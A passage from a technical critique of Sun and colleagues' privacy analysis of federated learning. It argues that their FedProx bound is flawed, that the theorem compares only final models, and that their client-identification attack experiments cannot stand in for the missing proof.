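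Sun and colleagues also analyse FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises moving away from the model at the start of the round. Their bound for it has the same flaw. The penalty limits how far a client can move the model in one round, but each round starts from where the last one ended, so with a linear loss the shifts still add up. A penalty on the distance from a fixed point, like the regularisation in the convex theorems, would pull the model back and erase old contributions.

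Sun and colleagues want to protect the averaged model when the server sends it back to the clients. But the clients receive a model in every round, and the theorem compares only the final models, so even a correct bound of this kind wouldn't cover everything the clients see.

Their attack experiments can't replace the missing proof. In one, an attacker intercepted the clients' messages and tried to identify ten target clients among 100. With σ = 0.1, the success rate stayed between 20% and 40% from round 200 to round 1,000, while with σ = 0.01 it rose from 40% to 70%. Each target is worth ten percentage points, so these changes represent only a few clients. The attacker used messages sent during training, so the experiment doesn't measure what the final model alone would reveal.
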